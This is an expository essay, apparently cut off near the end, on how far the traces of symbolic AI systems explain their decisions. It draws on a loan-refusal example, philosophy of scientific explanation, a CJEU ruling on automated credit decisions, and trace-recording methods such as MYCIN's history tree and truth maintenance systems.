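# Tracing symbolic AI decisions to first principles, and how far the traces explain behaviour

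## What symbolic systems, traces and principles are

A symbolic AI system is a computer program that decides by applying explicit rules to named facts. The facts describe a case, such as a patient's temperature or an applicant's income, and the rules are mostly conditionals of the form "if these things hold, conclude that". Since both use terms a person can read, the program can print a trace, which lists the steps that led from the facts to its decision. Advocates of symbolic AI consider this a main advantage over neural networks, which decide by arithmetic on learned numbers. Some also hold that a person can follow a symbolic system's decisions back to first principles. Whether that is true of a particular system depends on what its traces contain and on what "first principles" means, which is less settled than it sounds.

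### Rules, facts and the inference engine

The classic symbolic programs are the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which encoded the knowledge of human specialists. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics, describes the two usual parts of an expert system. The knowledge base holds facts and rules, and the inference engine chooses which rules to try, and in what order, and draws the conclusions. It helps to divide the knowledge base further into the rule base, which stays the same from case to case, and the facts of the current case. The chapter's definition of an expert system requires the program to be understandable, as well as to give expert-level solutions and take in new knowledge easily.

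An engine can run the rules in two directions. Suppose the rule base contains "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". In forward chaining, the engine starts from the data. Given A, it concludes B, and from B it concludes C. In backward chaining, it starts from a goal, such as establishing whether C holds. It searches for a rule that concludes C, finds that this rule needs B and that B needs A, and then looks A up or prompts the user for it. The logic that supports C is the same either way, but the engine's behaviour and the record it leaves are different. A forward-chaining engine may derive many conclusions that nobody needs, while a backward-chaining engine examines only rules and facts that could bear on its goal.

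### A loan refusal and its trace

For example, a lender's rule base might have four rules. The debt ratio is the share of the applicant's monthly income that goes to debt payments.

- Rule 1: if the applicant has been employed for at least 12 months, income is stable.
- Rule 2: if the applicant draws a pension, income is stable.
- Rule 3: if income is stable and the debt ratio is below 0.40, approve the loan.
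- Rule 4: if no rule approves the loan, refuse it.

The applicant is employed, has been in the job for 9 months, draws no pension and has a debt ratio of 0.35. A backward-chaining engine that tests every condition of a rule would leave this trace:

1. Goal: approve the loan. Rule 3 could do so. It needs stable income and a debt ratio below 0.40.
2. Sub-goal: stable income. Rule 1 needs at least 12 months of employment. Fact: 9 months. Rule 1 fails.
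3. Rule 2 needs a pension. Fact: no pension. Rule 2 fails.
4. No other rule concludes that income is stable. The sub-goal fails.
5. Sub-goal: debt ratio below 0.40. Fact: 0.35. The sub-goal succeeds.
6. Rule 3 fails, because one of its two conditions failed. No other rule approves a loan.
7. Rule 4 applies. Decision: refuse.

Step 5 appears in the trace only because of how the engine works. An engine that stopped evaluating rule 3 as soon as its first condition failed would never have checked the debt ratio, but it would still have refused the loan.

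Steps 4 and 6 record that the engine found no further rule to apply, while the other steps record that it applied one. An approval needs no steps like 4 and 6. If the applicant had been in the job for 14 months, rule 1 would have given stable income, rule 3 would have given approval, and the trace would contain only positive steps. The refusal depends on the engine searching the rules and failing to show that income is stable, which is weaker than showing that it is unstable. Through rule 4, the lender has chosen to treat the two alike. To check the refusal, a reader therefore has to trust or inspect the rest of the rule base as well as the trace.

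### The same decision from a neural network

A neural network could take the same three inputs, months employed (9), pension (0 for none) and debt ratio (0.35), and return the same answer. In a simple design each unit $j$ in a middle layer computes

$$h_j = \max(0,\; 9w_{j1} + 0\,w_{j2} + 0.35\,w_{j3} + b_j)$$

and an output unit takes a weighted sum of the $h_j$, adds a constant, and approves the loan if the total exceeds a threshold. Nobody writes the weights $w$ or the constants $b$ by hand. A training procedure adjusts them, little by little, until the network's outputs fit a set of past cases. With four middle units there are already 21 such numbers. Modern networks have millions and sometimes trillions, as Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), note in their review of research that combines deep learning with symbolic explanation.

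An engineer can log every multiplication the network performs, and the log will be complete and exact, but its steps, unlike those of the symbolic trace, have no stated meaning. The symbolic trace includes "stable income", a quantity that somebody defined and can argue about. Training determined what $h_3$ computes, and it may not correspond to any idea a loan officer has ever had.

### What the advocates claim

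Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) make an early version of the claim in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, using a similar case. They imagine a bank that screens mortgage applications with a machine learning algorithm. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. Yet approvals of black applicants keep falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified people, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, they argue, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it does this. If it is a decision tree (a branching series of tests) or a Bayesian network (a graph of variables joined by conditional probabilities), it is "much more transparent to programmer inspection", and an auditor may discover that it relies on whether applicants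 were born in, or used to live in, poor areas.

The claim drawn from this thought experiment is careful and comparative. It concerns programmers and auditors more than the refused applicant, and it does not involve first principles. It also does not separate symbolic from neural systems exactly, since an algorithm can learn a decision tree or a Bayesian network from data, just as it can learn a neural network's weights.

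*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, describes a common view in the field that logic-based methods are typically more transparent than statistical ones. It adds that a logical system with 200 rules may well be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but that the comparison is far less obvious at 100,000 of each. It also suggests that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. If that is right, transparency comes at least partly from modest size and parts with familiar names, and no type of method guarantees either.

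Doug Lenat, who spent four decades building a symbolic system called Cyc, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus make the strong form of the claim in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). They list sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, the first of which is explanation. A person who keeps asking "why is that?" should get increasingly fundamental knowledge, "ultimately bottoming out in first principles and 'given' ground truths", with a known source for each piece of evidence and each rule. They describe this as a higher standard than people usually hold one another to. They say Cyc produces a complete and auditable trace of every argument it makes, but Lenat is describing his own system, and the article supports the claim with an illustration rather than a test.

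In the example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether that person is smiling. The engine gets the situation in logical notation along with six common-sense axioms, among them that people love their children, that a loved one's significant accomplishment makes a person happy, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person is not smiling and combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. Because the axioms are taken as given, it rejects the assumption and concludes that the person is smiling. The chain of steps is the answer to "why?". Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument, not a proof, because axioms of this sort hold only by default; some people, for example, do not love their children.

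More recent advocacy mostly concerns neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. For instance, a neural network may supply facts to a symbolic reasoner. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) describe neural networks as black boxes whose individual predictions are hard to understand. They call neurosymbolic approaches the most promising path for applications that need structured knowledge, explainability and trustworthiness. They also caution that combining the two does not by itself make a system trustworthy, and mention evidence that the neural part can learn something other than what its designers intended.

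How much a neurosymbolic system's trace explains depends on how much of its computation is symbolic, and definitions of "neurosymbolic" vary a lot on this point. Belle and Marcus count a language model that calls a code interpreter. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, count a system only if symbolic structures with well-defined meanings take a direct part in its learning or inference.

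Even when much of a system is symbolic, its trace may leave out the interesting choices. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical proofs with a neural network and checks them in the formal language Lean. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), who advocate neurosymbolic AI, grant in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that AlphaProof's proofs can be verified but its reasons for proposing a particular lemma remain inside the network. A mathematician can trace every line of a proof back to axioms without learning how the system came to try it. Another approach is to translate a trained network into symbolic rules, which d'Avila Garcez (2025) makes central to the field in *Neurosymbolic AI*. He also calls this translation the field's main bottleneck and considers it a daunting, perhaps impossible, task for networks as large as language models.

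### Three things "first principles" can mean

The system refused the applicant's loan because no rule approved it. No rule approved it because the applicant's income did not count as stable, since rule 1 requires 12 months of employment and the applicant has 9. The trace contains no reason for the 12-month requirement, so it ends in a principle only in the sense of a rule the system was given. The first step in the daughter example ends the same way. "People love their children" is an axiom that somebody at Cyc's company could have typed in, and the deduction gives no reason for it.

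A second meaning is the domain knowledge that supports a rule. For the 12-month threshold, this might be a finding that people lose new jobs more often than old ones, and the fact that lost wages lead to missed payments. Computer scientists have long used the phrase in roughly this sense. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, contrasts diagnosis based on a description of how a device is built with diagnosis based on experts' rules of thumb, such as "when the device does this, that part has failed in 90% of cases".

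His running example is a small circuit of five logic gates that adds binary digits. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, but it outputs the reverse. The program has only a logical description of how the gates connect and what each one does when it works, with no statistics about past failures. It searches for the minimal sets of gates whose failure would make that description consistent with the outputs, and finds three. One contains only the first exclusive-or gate, which should have produced a 1. If it produced a 0 instead, both wrong outputs follow. The other two sets each contain a pair of gates that would both have to be faulty.

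By Reiter's standard, the loan system does not reason from first principles. Neither did the antibiotics program, which he gives as his example of the rule-of-thumb approach. Both are fully symbolic and can print their steps, so it seems that a system can have a trace that does not reach the knowledge behind its rules.

The phrase can also refer to the norm a rule is meant to serve. The lender's rules presumably exist so that it lends to people who can repay, and perhaps so that it treats similar applicants alike. Lenat and Marcus have norms in mind when they ask, later in their list, that an AI follow "guiding principles" such as not lying and not causing harm. They expect these principles to conflict, to change, and never to be universally agreed on, so we shouldn't expect a deduction to end at them as it ends at an axiom. The difference matters in the imagined mortgage bank. A trace there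 might read "applicant formerly lived in district X; refuse", which could be accurate in every line and never mention race. A reader would see the injustice only by comparing the rule with the norm against discrimination and checking who lives in district X.

The word "principles" also appears in case law. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract of 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. The assessment company told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and an Austrian court found this insufficient. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and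 principles it actually applied. "Principles" here most naturally means the rules as given, the method that produced this customer's score, rather than the economics or ethics behind it. The CJEU added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. A full trace handed over unedited could therefore be too long to meet this requirement.

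To judge the advocates' claim for a particular system, one first has to settle what makes a derivation an explanation. One then has to check whether the trace is complete, which of its facts the decision depended on, what justifies the rules, whether the symbols mean what their names suggest, whether the whole system remains manageable at full size, and whether reading the trace helps people understand the system. A comparison with neural networks is fair only after these steps.

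## When a derivation counts as an explanation

The trace of the loan refusal is a derivation, a chain of steps that each follow from the rules, the facts and earlier steps. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether deriving an event explains it. The modern debate started from the view that it does if the premises are of the right kind. This view is the closest in philosophy to the claim that a symbolic system's trace is its explanation. Two small counterexamples suggest that the view is at best incomplete, and both have counterparts in rule-based programs.

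### Explanation as derivation

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats explaining an event as deriving a description of it from general laws and statements of the conditions that held at the time. Its first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly, then rises fast. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws concern how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury, so the column drops. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands more than the glass did, and the column rises. Someone who knew the laws and the conditions could have deduced both movements in advance.

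Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include general laws that the deduction needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true. An argument that meets these requirements differs from a prediction only in being given after the event. By this standard, many everyday explanations are incomplete. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" includes no laws and too few conditions, so nobody could have predicted the accident from it.

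The loan trace fits this account well. The three facts about the applicant are the conditions. The lender's four rules, plus the statement that the program applies these rules and no others, take the place of laws. The refusal follows from these, and anyone with the file and the rules could have predicted it. The rules are not laws of nature, since the lender could change them tomorrow, but "this program refuses every loan that no rule approves" is a true generalisation as long as nobody alters the program.

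Hempel and Oppenheim require the premises of an explanation to be true. Suppose an applicant has been in the job for 14 months, but a clerk mistyped the start date and the file shows 9. A derivation that begins "the applicant has been employed for 9 months" has a false premise, so by their standard it does not explain the refusal. The fact that the file shows 9 months does explain it. A trace that prints "Fact: 9 months" does not distinguish between these two premises.

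### The flagpole and the pills

Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of this debate, credits the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger with the flagpole example. Suppose a flagpole 10 metres high stands on level ground and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow $s$ depends on the height of the pole $h$ and the angle of the sun $\theta$:

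$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the shadow is 10 metres long. This derivation meets all four requirements and seems to explain the shadow. But the equation also gives $h = s\tan\theta$, so we can derive a 10-metre pole from a 10-metre shadow and the same sun. The second derivation is just as valid and its premises are just as true, yet nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow. Salmon attributes the difference to the fact that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements do not mention causes, so both derivations meet them.

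Many symbolic systems infer causes from their effects. A medical program infers an infection from a fever and a laboratory result, and Reiter's diagnostic program infers a faulty gate from a circuit's wrong outputs. The trace of such an inference can explain why the program concluded that the patient has an infection, but not why the patient has one. Similarly, a surveyor's measurement of a pole's shadow explains the surveyor's belief about the pole's height, but not the height itself. The two kinds of explanation are easy to confuse because the last line of the trace describes the patient and does not mention the program. The loan trace ends in the program's own action, so confusion is less likely there, but it can still occur at the intermediate steps. For example, twelve months in a job is a sign of a stable income but may do little to make the income stable.

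The other counterexample comes from Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*:

- Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy.
- John Jones has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills.
- Therefore, John Jones has avoided pregnancy.

The deduction is valid, its premises are true, and its conclusion depends on the generalisation. But Jones would have avoided pregnancy without the pills. Salmon adds a similar case from Henry Kyburg, in which a sample of table salt supposedly dissolves in water because someone has cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under such a spell dissolves in water. In each case the derivation cites a fact that does not change how likely the outcome is. Salmon later wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*.

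A rule base can reproduce this fault. Suppose the lender adds a fifth rule: if the applicant has been employed for less than 12 months, draws no pension and has a debt ratio below 0.40, refuse the loan. The program can now derive the refusal from rule 5 and three true facts, all of which the derivation needs. An applicant who reads it might think the low debt ratio counted against them, but if the ratio were higher, rule 4 would refuse the loan instead of rule 5. Southwick (1991) gives a less contrived example in *Explaining reasoning*, a review of explanation in expert systems, observing that most such systems contain extra rules for bookkeeping or efficiency, which appear in the explanations even though nobody needs them to follow the reasoning.

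One response to the counterexamples is to keep the derivation and add a condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes one such proposal, by the philosopher Michael Strevens. He begins with a derivation that runs from causes to effects, which excludes the inference from shadow to pole. He then removes every premise the deduction does not need, or replaces it with a weaker one that still suffices. That should remove the premise about the pills, since it is enough that Jones is a man. Computer scientists use a similar formal procedure, which looks for a smallest set of facts that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are. For the loan, that set is 9 months of employment and no pension.

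### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward (2000) instead argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that an explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if the factors it cites had been different. The change in a factor has to come from an intervention, an idealised experiment that alters the factor and can affect the outcome only through it. Woodward's example is a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm. A forecaster can use the reading to predict storms, but if someone nails the needle at "high", the storm still arrives, so the reading does not explain the storm.

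The same test works for the flagpole. Sawing the pole in half shortens the shadow to 5 metres, but erasing the far end of the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole's height. Similarly, Jones could stop taking the pills and still not become pregnant.

Woodward also relaxes the requirement that explanations cite laws. A generalisation can explain if it is "invariant", meaning that it would still hold under at least some interventions on the factors it relates. It may have exceptions, and may hold only in one place or for a limited time. This account fits a lender's rule, which holds inside one company until someone edits it.

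To apply the test to the loan, one changes the facts in the file and runs the original four rules again:

| Months employed | Pension | Debt ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | no | 0.35 | refuse (the actual case) |
| 12 | no | 0.35 | approve |
| 9 | yes | 0.35 | approve |
| 9 | no | 0.10 | refuse |
| 9 | no | 0.50 | refuse |
| 12 | no | 0.50 | refuse |

Length of employment and the lack of a pension each affect the decision, so both belong in the explanation. With those two facts unchanged, the debt ratio makes no difference. Step 5 of the trace, which records that the ratio passed its test, is therefore not part of the explanation for why the program refused this loan.

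But step 5 is useful to an applicant who wants to know whether three more months in the job would be enough, because it shows that the debt ratio already passes. An engine that stops at the first failed condition would produce a shorter trace that omits this, although it would include everything that made the difference to the decision. A trace can therefore explain a refusal without containing enough information to work out how to avoid another.

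The second row of the table also applies only if the number in the file changes and everything else stays the same. The applicant can do nothing but wait three months, and in that time the debt ratio may rise or the lender may rewrite its rules, so the outcome in the table isn't guaranteed. Waiting is not an intervention in Woodward's sense, because it can change the decision by several routes at once.

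### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, one must cite something in the history of the actual event that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. In one of his examples, Jones develops paresis, a brain disease that affects a minority of people with untreated syphilis, and Smith, who never had syphilis, does not. Jones's syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith got paresis. It would still fail Hempel and Oppenheim's test, because it does not show that Jones was bound to get the disease.

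The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this idea to AI in a 2019 review of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences. He concluded that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, even when they don't state the alternative, and that they expect one or two selected causes rather than the whole chain.

The right explanation of the loan refusal depends on which alternative the applicant has in mind. If they ask why the program refused the loan instead of approving it, the answer is that they have neither 12 months in the job nor a pension. If they ask why a colleague with the same debt ratio got a loan, the answer may be that the colleague has worked there for 14 months. If they ask why the program did not pass the case to a loan officer, the answer is that the lender's rules allow only approval and refusal, whoever the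 applicant is. The trace of this case contains no step about that restriction, so one has to look at the rule base to find it.

Expert systems could handle some contrastive questions early on. Southwick describes a 1977 extension of MYCIN, the antibiotics program, that accepted questions such as why the program had not used a particular rule for a particular organism.

In a related example from Bromberger, someone asks why a live oak keeps its leaves in winter, and a proper response is "All live oaks do!" As Salmon reports, Bromberger thought this response rejects the question instead of answering it, because the question assumes that this tree is unusual. The last step of the loan trace, "Rule 4 applies. Decision: refuse", is a similar response. Rule 4 refuses every loan that no rule approves, so citing it does not distinguish this applicant from any other the lender refused.

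If a short answer such as "you have only been in your job for 9 months, and you have no pension" is the explanation, the rest of the trace can be seen as evidence for it. Salmon's history describes a similar suggestion by Michael Scriven, one of Hempel's early critics. Scriven's example is that a car radiator burst because the owner left the car outside without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10 degrees Fahrenheit. He considers this explanation complete without the law that water expands when it freezes, which is needed only if someone doubts the explanation. On this view, somebody still has to select the explanation from the trace.

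### Three questions about a decision

The accounts so far concern why things happen. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out that to explain a decision often means to justify it, and that the philosophers' models never aimed to cover this use of the word. Someone who asks a lender to explain a refusal may want an answer to any of three questions:

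- What did the program do? The answer lists the rules and facts it used, and perhaps the order in which it tried them.
- Why was that reasonable? The answer gives the reasons for having the rules, such as evidence that people in new jobs miss more payments.
- What would the program do in other cases? The answer covers this applicant with different facts, and other applicants.

Researchers on expert systems classified explanations in their own way, which only partly overlaps with these questions. Southwick distinguishes trace, strategic and deep explanations, using the example of a car-repair program that identifies a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine. The trace explanation is that the user reported a spluttering engine, and that under one of the program's rules a coughing engine may have a faulty filter. The strategic explanation is that the engine has three subsystems to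 check, and that the program began with the fuel system because the symptoms suggested a fuel problem. The deep explanation is that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails.

Trace explanations describe what the program did in terms of its rules, and strategic explanations describe it in terms of its method. A deep explanation supplies the domain knowledge behind the rule, which helps to show that the conclusion was reasonable. It requires a model of how engines work, which the rules do not contain, so Southwick concludes that a trace alone cannot justify a conclusion. Even a deep explanation would not settle whether a rule is fair.

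None of the three kinds is designed to show what the program would do in other cases. A trace helps, since rule 1 applies to every applicant. But to predict the decision in another case from rule 1, a reader has to know that no other rule affects it. The surest way to find out is to run the program on that case, as in the table above.

A good answer to one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that a language model may predict a person's choice correctly and give a plausible reason for it without having identified what produced the choice. Wang therefore asks researchers to specify what they mean to explain, such as which information a person attended to, and then to show that their evidence would rule out a system that only gives plausible reasons. Similarly, an employee at the lender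 who knows only that the program refused the loan could write that people new to their jobs are a higher risk. That might be a sound reason for refusing, but the program might have refused because of the debt ratio.

### Decisions that the rules constitute

A defender of traces could object that flagpoles and barometers are the wrong comparison, because some rules create facts, whereas physical laws only describe what happens anyway. In chess, a position is checkmate because the king is under attack and no legal move ends the attack. This is the definition of checkmate, so someone who asked for a mechanism behind it would have misunderstood the game. Similarly, if a statute grants a benefit to every resident over 67, a resident's entitlement follows from the statute and the resident's age, and there is no further fact to find. On this view, the lender's refusal is the result of applying the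 lender's rules, so the derivation is all the explanation there could be. Woodward's account does not exclude this, since he offers it only as an account of causal explanation.

I think the objection is right that such a derivation can fully state what the decision was based on. It also removes the worry about direction, because the facts ground the decision and not the reverse. But irrelevant premises are still a problem. Suppose someone explains a checkmate by saying that the king is under attack, that no legal move helps, and that White still has both rooks. Checkmate follows from these statements, but the rooks may have nothing to do with it. Rule 5 would mislead an applicant in the same way, even if the lender has full authority to adopt it.

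The objection also covers only part of the loan trace. The lender's rules can constitute approval and refusal, since these are the lender's own acts. They can also constitute "stable income" if the lender uses the phrase only as a label for 12 months in a job or a pension. If the phrase has its ordinary meaning, rule 1 is a claim about the world that may be false. The objection does not apply to a medical program, because no rule could constitute an infection.

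A program that applies a statute works from somebody's translation of the statute into code. Its derivation therefore establishes the program's conclusion but not the resident's entitlement, which depends on the statute itself. Someone refused a loan can also fairly ask why the lender has its rules, whereas chess players seldom need a reason for the rules of chess.

### What European law requires

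Southwick proposes judging an explanation by whether it enables the user to act on the system's conclusion or refute it. He warns that some explanations satisfy people without giving them what they would need to disagree. European data protection law has a similar aim. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case of the customer refused a phone contract for 10 euros a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision mechanism worked and of its result. The right applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. Its main purpose is to let that person express a view and contest the decision.

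The company's description of its procedure and principles must therefore let the person understand which of their data it used, however complex the processing is. For credit profiling like that in the case, the CJEU said that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is essentially Woodward's test. The loan applicant's explanation might read: "We considered your length of employment, any pension and your debt ratio. With 12 months in your job, or with a pension, you would have got the loan."

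The Austrian court that referred the case had a much longer disclosure in mind. Its expert thought the customer should receive at least her personal data, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value the company gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The small neural network in the loan example illustrates why the CJEU does not accept a complex formula on its own as an explanation. An engineer could use the network's 21 numbers to compute the decision for any applicant, but most applicants could not use them to find out what to change.

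The explanation must also describe what the company "actually applied". Researchers call an account faithful if it reports the computation that produced the decision. The Austrian court saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's account was not faithful. The information it gave the customer, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month. The CJEU held that the company must explain how it arrived at the actual result, and that the customer's right to an explanation covers any difference between that result and the information she was given.

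The ruling does not require the company to show that its principles are good. A lender could apparently comply by accurately describing a poorly chosen threshold, and the applicant would then have to contest it.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. The CJEU held that a company in this position must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A lender with a symbolic system might need to use the same trace to produce a few sentences for the applicant and a much fuller record for the authority.

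## Recording the trace and checking that nothing is missing

A lender can give an authority the full record of a decision only if its program kept one. A program can apply its rules, reach a conclusion and discard every intermediate step. Somebody has to decide what the program records, and this choice limits the questions people can later answer from the trace.

### MYCIN's history tree

MYCIN, the antibiotics program, worked backward from its goals, like the engine in the loan example. As it ran, it built a record that *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, calls a history tree. Each node is a goal, such as finding the identity of an organism. The node lists the question MYCIN asked the physician about that goal, the rules it tried and the outcome of each rule. If a rule failed, the node also lists the condition responsible. When a rule needed information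 MYCIN did not yet have, MYCIN made finding it a new goal and added a node for that goal below the node that contained the rule.

Their example concerns a bacterium from a patient's blood. The top goal was to identify the bacterium. RULE003 could help to identify it but required its category, so finding the category became a goal one level down. RULE037 could establish the category but depended on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN had no rule for finding that out, so it prompted the physician for the answer.

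The physician could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then moved one level up the tree and printed its current goal, which was to determine the category, and RULE037, which connected the question to that goal. It divided the rule's conditions into those already established and those still open. The established conditions were that the bacterium was gram-negative (a result of a standard stain), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the infection also came from outside the hospital, there would be "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the bacterium belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. After a second WHY, MYCIN moved up to the goal of determining the bacterium's identity. RULE003 would propose members of the family as candidates if their oxygen needs matched the bacterium's.

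The HOW command moved down the tree to the evidence. When the physician asked how MYCIN knew that the bacterium was facultative, it cited RULE027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the physician asked how it knew the result of the stain, it cited the physician's answer to question 11. Repeated WHYs therefore end at a goal the designers built in, and repeated HOWs end at something the user typed, so neither command leads to a reason for having RULE037.

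After the consultation, MYCIN could answer other questions from the same tree. When asked how it had used the bacterium's oxygen needs, it listed three rules that had used them, five that had failed because of them, and nine that would have used them but had failed for other reasons. It could also report that it had skipped RULE112 to avoid circular reasoning, since using that rule to find the bacterium's identity would have required the identity already, by way of three other rules.

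Randall Davis, who developed the WHY and HOW commands, explains the method in *Explanation* (1980). The designer chooses the smallest event worth recording, in this case an attempt to apply a rule, and adds code to the inference engine to log each one. The designer then picks a framework that helps people follow the record, such as the tree of goals, and writes a program to present the record that way. Davis assumes that replaying a program's actions explains them if the level of detail is right. He thinks this is plausible for symbolic reasoning but not for numerical work, since replaying the arithmetic for an electrical network would teach very little physics.

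The method also records only what the rules do. Much of the code that limited the number and side effects of the drugs MYCIN recommended was ordinary Lisp, outside the rule base. A physician could trace each step MYCIN took to identify the bacterium and still not find out why it had chosen that combination of drugs.

### Proof trees

In Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, a program is a set of rules, and running it means searching for a proof of some statement. A few lines of extra code are enough to make the interpreter build a proof tree as it searches. If the loan applicant had been in the job for 14 months, the tree would be:

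- Approve, by rule 3
  - Stable income, by rule 1
    - Employed for at least 12 months (fact: 14)
  - Debt ratio below 0.40 (fact: 0.35)

The tree contains only the branches that succeeded, which is enough for an approval.

Refusals work differently because rule 4 becomes "refuse if not approve" in Prolog, where "not" means that the search for a proof of approval ended without finding one. Logic programmers call this negation as failure. A failed search produces no proof, so an ordinary proof tree for the refusal has two lines, "refuse, by rule 4" and "no proof of approve". It omits everything in the original trace about employment, pensions and debt.

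A system called s(CASP) can fill this gap by using the rules for a conclusion to derive a rule for when that conclusion fails. Rules 1 and 2 give two ways to have a stable income, so income is not stable if the applicant has neither 12 months in the job nor a pension. s(CASP) can then build a tree under "not approve" showing that the income is not stable because 9 months is less than 12 and there is no pension. The derived rule depends on the assumption that the program contains every way to have a stable income.

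### Truth maintenance

Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in the late 1970s, keep records so that a program can withdraw a conclusion when its support disappears, without starting again. The reasoning program reports each inference to the truth maintenance system, which works out what the program should currently believe. The literature calls this report a "justification", but "support record" is a less confusing name because the report records which premises a conclusion came from, not why the program has the rule it used.

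*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes Doyle's design, in which a support record has two lists. The statements on one list must be "in", meaning that the program believes them, and those on the other must be "out", meaning that it does not. For the loan, the record for "refuse" has an empty "in" list and has "approve" on its "out" list, which shows explicitly that the refusal depends on the program not believing "approve". If the file later shows 12 months of employment, "stable income" and "approve" become "in" and "refuse" becomes "out". De Kleer points out that not believing a statement is different from believing its negation.

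Doyle's system keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so its records describe the case as it stands. De Kleer's version instead gives each conclusion a label, which lists the sets of assumptions that would support it. Let $E$ be the assumption that the applicant has been employed for at least 12 months, $P$ that the applicant draws a pension, and $D$ that the debt ratio is below 0.40. The engine reports three inferences:

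$$E \Rightarrow \text{stable} \qquad P \Rightarrow \text{stable} \qquad \text{stable},\, D \Rightarrow \text{approve}$$

Either $E$ or $P$ is enough to establish a stable income, so the label for stable income is $\{E\}, \{P\}$. Approval also needs $D$, so the system adds $D$ to each of these sets and gets $\{E, D\}, \{P, D\}$. The set $\{E, P, D\}$ would also support approval, but the system leaves it out of the label because it contains a smaller set that is sufficient.

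DeCoste (1991) gives four conditions for a label, which lists the sets of assumptions that support a conclusion. Each set must be consistent, the conclusion must follow from each set, and no listed set may contain another. The label must also be complete, meaning that any consistent set of assumptions that supports the conclusion contains one of the listed sets.

Only $D$ is true of the refused applicant. Neither $\{E, D\}$ nor $\{P, D\}$ is a subset of $\{D\}$, so approval does not follow, and the label shows that it would if $E$ or $P$ were added. A label therefore covers cases other than the current one, unlike a history tree or a proof tree.

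The basic version does not accept negated conditions, so the lender could not enter rule 4 as it stands. One workaround is to add an assumption $N$, "no rule approves", and declare it incompatible with $\{E, D\}$ and with $\{P, D\}$. The label of "refuse" is then $\{N\}$, which is correct but gives the applicant no useful information.

Labels can also become very large. Provan (1988) showed that for almost all inputs, the work of finding every minimal set of supports grows exponentially with the number of assumptions. If approval had 20 conditions and an applicant could meet each in two ways, the label would contain $2^{20}$ sets, more than a million.

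A label is complete only with respect to the inferences the engine reports. De Kleer's system treats each statement as an uninterpreted symbol, so it can't check whether an inference follows from the lender's rules. It also can't detect an inference that the engine makes but doesn't report.

### Answer sets and proof logs

In answer set programming, the programmer writes rules and a solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of statements that satisfy all the rules and in which every statement has non-circular support. The widely used solver clingo normally returns answer sets without showing how their statements were derived, so other tools have to supply the derivations.

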